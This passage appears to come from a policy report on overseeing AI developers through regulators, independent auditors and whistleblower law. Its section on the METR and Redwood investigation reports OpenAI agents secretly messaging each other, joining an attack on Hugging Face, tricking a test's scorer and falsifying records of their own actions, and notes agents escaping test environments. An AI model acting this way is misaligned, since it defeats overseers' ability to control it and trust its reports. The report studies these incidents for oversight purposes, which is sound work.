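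The NRC has good procedures but has not always been willing to use its powers. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio because of possible cracks, but the agency let the owner keep running it for several more weeks. When workers inspected the reactor, they found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in its steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's finances had influenced the delay.

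The NRC also has an easier subject than an AI regulator would, because reactors change slowly and each has a detailed licence against which an inspector can check a worker's claim. But there are far fewer leading AI developers than nuclear plants. Stationing ten inspectors at each of six developers would take only 60 people. Even if each earned $557,000, the reported median pay for an Anthropic engineer, their salaries would total about $33 million a year. Federal pay rules are a harder problem, because they limit most salaries to well under half of what that engineer earns.

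### The bills that would create a federal regulator

Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan |
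| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Control over release | The Commerce Secretary could block it | The developer would need approval first | The government could block dangerous models |
| Distinctive feature | Limits on how fast capabilities grow | A full licensing system | No binding federal safety standards |

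The SAFE AI Act is the closest to the nuclear model. An employee who found a problem could talk to a government evaluator in the same building, who might already have access to the test results. The evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which matters because most current rules take effect when a product goes on sale. The law would still have to explicitly cover experimental models like the one in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI was testing rather than using.

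The MONITOR Act would do the most to shift the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer. If a developer needs approval to release a model, an unresolved safety report is a reason for the regulator to withhold it. Without a licensing system, the regulator has to find enough evidence to intervene before the release date. However, an understaffed licensing office could delay harmless and useful models for months.

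Binding federal standards would also help employees, because S.1792, the pending whistleblower bill, would protect reports of breaches of federal law involving AI. An employee could report that a company had broken a standard without having to prove that a danger was substantial and specific.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in the spring of 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until late 2028. Until then, employees' reports would be one of the few ways the secretary could learn that an emergency order was needed. Hashim and colleagues call the act the strongest of the three proposals. It is also the only one with a Republican sponsor, but it has just one and would need many more votes to pass.

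### Capture and political misuse

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation they want and use it for their own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. AI companies could achieve it because they employ most of the experts, can offer officials well-paid jobs, and can help write the law.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let the government block some AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Anthropic confirmed the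 draft was its own and described its proposals as sensible policies it had supported publicly since June.

A company that asks for regulation is not necessarily trying to capture the regulator, and Anthropic's draft would create a power to block models, which no federal statute now provides. But the limits of that power matter a great deal to whistleblowers, because an official who received proof that a model gave expert help with conventional explosives could not block it under the draft, even if an attack might kill 200 people. The word "imminent" could also exclude a model likely to cause a disaster in a year.

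Smaller companies have a different reason to worry, which is that fixed compliance costs take a larger share of their revenue. If complying with a licensing system costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.1% for one that earns $20 billion. Large developers might welcome rules that keep competitors out. Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small companies by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models, although a small company can also train a dangerous model.

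Kokotajlo told the senators that if the industry's support for slower development is sincere, outsiders will see progress towards automated AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI fall below its present trend. Watching that trend is a good way to judge a rule about the pace of development, but it wouldn't show whether a regulator was ignoring reports about security or a skipped test.

Political misuse is a danger even if the industry has no influence. An official who can block a model can also threaten to do so unless the company changes how the model answers questions about the president. The official can also approve a political ally's model despite a serious warning. All three bills would place the regulator in a department whose head the president can dismiss. Izaguirre reports that President Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax" and has signed an agreement that largely lets companies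 police themselves. A president with that view could decline to enforce a strong law, and one who disliked a particular company could use the law against it.

A government might act on every whistleblower report about a company it disliked and ignore reports about companies it favored. Congress could make such favoritism harder by requiring officials to give written reasons for blocking or refusing to block a model, and by letting an inspector general see which reports the regulator had set aside. It could also make emergency orders expire after a few weeks unless a judge extended them. Some of these safeguards would slow officials down, so they fit long orders better than short ones.

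None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could still act if the federal government refused. But state attorneys general have political interests too, and most, including California's, are elected. A voter might reasonably wonder whether OpenAI was right to complain of being singled out. Bonta could address that concern by sending the same demand for records to every large developer in the state. This would also make it harder for any developer to tell whether one of its employees had been talking to his office.

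## Whether independent auditors can fill the role

Congress has not yet created a regulator with its own technical staff, so for now much of the outside checking of AI companies falls to auditors. An auditor could help an employee who sees a danger by finding it independently, by hearing her concern in confidence, or by making the company fix it. Outside investigators have shown they can learn a lot when a company gives them access. However, employees who talk to them have little legal protection, and an auditor who finds a danger cannot order the company to act.

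### What METR and Redwood saw at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack. In their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days on OpenAI's premises, for which they took no payment. They worked with:

- about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did, including their written reasoning;
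- about 1.2 million entries from the message board that the agents used to communicate;
- what nine OpenAI researchers told them in conversation; and
- free use of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data.

The investigation was meant to last two days, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice because of gaps in the data. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. The researchers significantly expanded and revised their report because of the extra visits. If the investigation had ended on schedule, it would have relied on a much smaller sample selected by the company under investigation.

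Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks in a cybersecurity test and aimed to trick the program that scored it. The agents also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications.

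The 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). According to the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. The public therefore didn't have to rely only on OpenAI's account of what its agents had done. But the investigators were explaining an attack that Hugging Face had already made public, so their success doesn't show that auditors would have found the stray agents in June, when an employee might have noticed them.

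### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI and the investigators limited the work to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered the models, their instructions and their behaviour, but not what managers knew or decided, so an employee who thought executives had ignored a warning would have found no answer in the report. The investigators also did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised other systems, whether the company's planned fixes would help, or how the behaviour arose in training.

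Even on the seven questions, the investigators depended on OpenAI. They could request data but could not search the company's systems themselves. They could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign that this was false.

They also had little time. If all three had spent ten hours a day just reading transcripts, they would have had about eight minutes for each, and many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors that took them some time to notice, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. That risk would be much more serious when investigating models that were trying to deceive people.

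OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. In return, the investigators could put a statement at the top saying whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention. They reported that it had not. Other auditors should ask for the same right, so that readers know when a report is incomplete even if they can't know what is missing.

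Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent", while Kokotajlo complained to the Senate about how little METR was allowed to see. The two views are compatible because no developer had to let anyone in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers cheated, escaped from test environments or acted against their users' intentions. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data.

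### Checking whether a company follows its own rules

Auditors could also visit before anything goes wrong. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* proposes that an outside organisation check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Such a review would not check whether the framework is good enough, so a company with a weak framework could pass and still release a dangerous model.

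The paper compares six kinds of reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms know how to run a review and keep secrets, but they have little experience of advanced AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR understand the models but had never carried out a compliance review. The paper therefore suggests combining them, and sets out three packages that a company could choose from:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
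|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Published policies, organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also technical systems, such as monitoring tools and code |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Effect on the company's plans | None | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
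| Timing | Occasional | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist package would do almost nothing for an employee with a concern. The reviewer would never speak to her, and a bad result would not delay anything. The other two packages are better but slow. If a company breaks its framework at a random point in the year, the next annual review will begin six months later on average, by which time the model is probably on sale. The paper also considers reviews triggered by particular events. A review before each major release would be better timed to the danger, although it would cost more.

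Reviewers also need rules they can check. The paper quotes a line from Anthropic's 2025 framework under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before some decisions. Anthropic complies with that line whether or not it asks anyone, so a reviewer has nothing to test, just as an employee has no clear breach to report. The paper therefore suggests that reviewers list the commitments that need clearer wording.

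Giving outsiders access also has risks. The paper cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access customer data held by the bank Capital One. A developer can limit this risk by recording which files reviewers open and letting them read the most sensitive ones only in a secure room.

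### Why employees hold back from reviewers

Employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not told senior managers, according to research cited in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. A reviewer who interviews staff can therefore learn things that a review of documents would miss. But the paper expects many employees to censor themselves, and not only because of secrecy agreements or the money they stand to make from a release:

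- They may fear retaliation from colleagues as well as managers.
- They may think that nothing will change.
- Their team may have a code of silence. In one experiment, people were willing to behave dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward.
- They may worry about the company's legal position. A review showing that managers knew of a danger and did nothing could help someone prove negligence in court.

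The paper suggests anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers, clear instructions from managers about what staff should tell reviewers, bonuses for compliance, and penalties for breaking the rules.

Clear written instructions may be the easiest of these remedies to adopt and among the most useful. Korbak's job at OpenAI included talking to METR, and he says the company dismissed him over how he did so. A written rule that staff may tell the auditor anything relevant to the review would make such a dismissal much harder to justify. The company could still list exceptions, such as model weights.

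Private interviews protect employees only if the auditor interviews enough of them. If the auditor speaks to all 30 people on a project, managers can't easily tell who raised a problem. Bonuses for compliance are riskier, because a team that would lose its bonus if a reviewer found a breach has another reason to keep quiet.

### Proposals for auditing standards

Until recently, nobody had defined what an audit of an AI developer should involve. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. An audit at the lowest level covers a particular system for a limited time. At the highest level, verification is continuous and thorough enough to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all developers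 of advanced AI, and the next one up as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI seems closer to the lower end because it was short and used data the company supplied.

A scale like this would help an employee judge what an audit means. If her company announces that it passed an audit at the lowest level, the auditor may never have looked for the problem she found.

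Other proposals deal with the auditors themselves. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) proposes minimum qualifications, defined criteria, independent checks on audit quality, and disclosure of any commercial relationship before the audit begins. Reports would also have to state what the auditor did not examine. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would profit from a rule that favoured such firms. The worry behind the proposal is still reasonable, because without common standards two companies can both claim to have been independently assessed when only one assessment was rigorous.

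Desai sees progress in a new service from AIUC, which certifies AI agents, and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. It combines a standard examination of a company's data controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. The service should help businesses that buy AI products, but it is less clear that it would reveal a danger in a model the company has not released.

Someone will also need to enforce these standards. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can fine or ban them. Nobody has comparable power over AI auditors.

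### When the audited company chooses and pays

Good standards do not remove the auditor's main conflict of interest. A company that hires its own auditor can replace one that is too critical, and most auditors know it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes that the pressure may be greatest on small firms, because one large client can provide much of their revenue. An auditor that also sells the company advice has even more to lose, and may review controls it helped design. The value of a good reputation gives auditors a reason to report problems, but in the cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, auditors who exposed a fraud often lost the client.

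METR avoided part of the problem by refusing payment. It still needed OpenAI's permission to enter the building, and a group that depends on access to unreleased models has reason to stay on good terms with the companies that have them. Nothing in the METR and Redwood report suggests that they softened their findings, but a reader cannot tell how the need for a company's goodwill affects what an auditor asks for.

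### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict comes from factories in India. Because of a 1996 court ruling, highly polluting plants in the state of Gujarat had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and published the results as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

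They took 473 plants and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for two years, 2009 and 2010. The others carried on as before. The new rules changed several things at once:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop around for a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. It was high enough to cover a proper audit, which the market price often was not.
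3. Independent engineers visited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and measured the same pollutants again. The auditors knew that these back-checks, as the researchers called them, might happen.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

To find out how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to plants that had stayed in it. The auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The engineers' measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit.

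Auditors under the new rules, which stopped plants from choosing and paying them, were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so it is unlikely that the old system had simply attracted worse auditors.

The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, with the largest reductions at the plants that had been polluting most. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off, so owners had good reason to care about an accurate report. In 2015 the regulator changed its rules to assign auditors at random.

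The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because the plants got them as a package. Random assignment might do little without the back-checks, for example. A related experiment by the same economists suggests that more information isn't enough to reduce pollution. They arranged for some plants in Gujarat to receive about twice as many government inspections, with the extra ones assigned at random, and average pollution hardly changed. The regulator mostly punished extreme violations, which its own inspectors were already good at finding.

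### Applying the Gujarat rules to AI

An AI version would need a body outside the industry to run the pool and decide who audits whom. Developers would pay into the pool, perhaps in proportion to their spending on computing power. Congress may have to settle this soon, because the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would both have independent organisations test the models.

Back-checks might be the easiest part to copy. A second team could repeat one in five of the first auditor's tests without saying in advance which ones. Suppose a small evaluation firm earns $1 million a year from one developer, and a critical report would cut its chance of renewing the contract from 90% to 50%. An honest report then costs the firm $400,000 on average. If a softened report has a 2% chance of being discovered, honesty is in the firm's financial interest only if discovery would cost it more than $20 million. If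 back-checks raise that chance to 20%, the figure falls to $2 million. These numbers are invented, but a firm that small might well lose $2 million in future work and could hardly lose $20 million.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat. Gujarat had plenty of auditors who could measure smoke, but very few organisations can test whether an advanced model would help someone make biological weapons. If there were three qualified auditors and six developers, each developer would have a good idea of who would audit it. Developers would also have to show their most valuable secrets to people they had not chosen, so whoever ran the pool would have to check auditors' backgrounds and ban them from working for competitors.

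The biggest difference is in what the auditor measures. Two competent engineers who test the same chimney should get similar readings, but two competent evaluators might reasonably disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. A back-check that reaches a different conclusion therefore does not prove that anyone lied. The method would work best for factual questions, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised and reported the scores correctly.

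### The duty of financial auditors to go to the SEC

Even an honest auditor may find that the company ignores it. For listed companies in the United States, Congress dealt with this in 1995 by adding Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act. An accountant who comes across a possible illegal act during an audit has to take these steps:

1. Work out whether the act is likely to have happened and how it could affect the accounts.
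2. Tell the company's managers, and make sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
3. Report to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken proper action, and the auditor expects this failure to justify a non-standard audit report or its own resignation.
4. Wait for the board to tell the SEC, which it must do within one business day, and to send the auditor a copy of the notice.
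5. Send its own report to the SEC within one more business day if the copy does not arrive. An auditor who resigns still has to do this.

No private party can sue the auditor over what it writes in that report, and the SEC can fine an auditor who deliberately fails to send one. Managers therefore know they can't end the matter by changing auditors.

The SEC rarely receives such reports. According to a review by Congress's General Accounting Office, it got about 30 between 1996 and mid-2003, a period that included the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The number may be low because boards usually fix the problem before the auditor has to go further, or because auditors avoid the conclusion that would force them to report a client. Both are probably true, but the count alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

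AI auditors have no equivalent duty under SB 53 or the companies' promises to the White House. Their contracts may forbid them to tell the authorities what they find, because SB 53's ban on such contracts protects only covered employees of the developer.

Section 10A itself might cover safety violations that an AI company's accountants discover. It defines an illegal act as a violation of any law, which includes SB 53. If Anthropic's accountants learned that the company had skipped a test required by its safety framework, they would have to make sure the audit committee knew, unless they thought the breach clearly inconsequential. They would probably not have to tell the SEC, because SB 53's largest fine for a breach would not be material to the accounts of a company that size.

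An AI version of Section 10A would need a different trigger, such as a serious danger or a breach of the framework that the board has not corrected within a week. The auditor would then report to the California Attorney General or to a federal regulator. Congress or a state legislature could write such a rule without deciding how safe a model has to be. The rule would matter a lot to employees, because telling the auditor would start a process that their managers could not stop.

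### The White House Accord

The six companies' current promises fall well short of that. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain, "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

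- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing independently; and
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates the companies agreed on in early December. SpaceX took part in place of xAI, which it now owns.

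| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Each company appoints its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat once did. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check it against. Stan notes that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai objects that the accord does not define independence or who is qualified to judge it.

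The auditor reports to the board committee, which is better than reporting to the executives who want to release the model. The committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any serious problem the auditor finds. But the accord does not require the company to delay a release or tell the government, and it sets no penalty for doing nothing. A committee that supports the chief executive can read the report and do nothing. Even if the committee uses its right to overrule him, it may not have enough support to make the decision last, as OpenAI's board found in 2023.

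Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but described it as only "a start". The accord mentions possible future laws but does not commit anyone to them.

A company could make its promise enforceable by writing the audit into the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish. Skipping the audit would then violate state law, and section 1102.5 would protect any employee in California who reported the violation. No company has to do this by any of the dates agreed in December.

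The accord may still help whistleblowers indirectly. Once an auditor has written a critical report, directors can't easily claim that nobody told them. An employee who knows about the report can tell the California Attorney General exactly which document to demand. If the company has told investors that its auditor found no serious problems, she may also be able to report the company to the SEC for misleading them.

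### Whether the law protects an employee who talks to an auditor

Most whistleblower laws protect a report only if it goes to a recipient on their list. An outside auditor is rarely on it.

| Law | Is a report to an outside auditor protected? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, because outside auditors are not on its list of recipients |
| California's section 1102.5 | Probably not, because it has a similar list |
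| S.1792, if enacted | Arguable, if the auditor works for the company and has authority to investigate |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Arguable on the same ground, but only for reports of fraud or a breach of SEC rules |
| EU directive | Yes, if the company has appointed the auditor to run its internal channel and the report concerns a covered breach |

Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to a person "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct, and S.1792 has similar wording. An employee could argue that an auditor under contract meets this description, but the argument is weakest for the most independent auditors. An auditor assigned and paid from a central pool, as in Gujarat, would clearly not be working for the employer. An employee who spoke to METR's researchers would also have had trouble making this argument, because METR took no payment from OpenAI.

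The EU directive lets companies use a third party to receive internal reports, and its introductory text mentions auditors as an example. A developer in California could make a similar arrangement, because SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous internal process but does not specify who must run it. A court would still have to decide whether a report made that way had gone to a permitted recipient. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by expanding the lists of permitted recipients in SB 53 and S.1792 to include any auditor that the company has engaged or a regulator has assigned. This would be a smaller step than protecting disclosures to outside safety groups in general, since the company or the regulator has already allowed the auditor to see confidential information.

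Until then, an employee who wants to speak to an auditor should first make the same report to someone on the list. Suppose a safety tester in San Francisco knows her company has hidden a failed test from its auditor. She can write to the Attorney General and speak to the auditor later the same day. If the company dismisses her and says it did so because she spoke to the auditor, she can argue that her letter contributed to the dismissal, provided she can show the company knew or suspected she had sent it. The company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for speaking to the auditor even if she had not sent the letter, and it would have to explain to a judge why it didn't want its auditor to know about the failed test.
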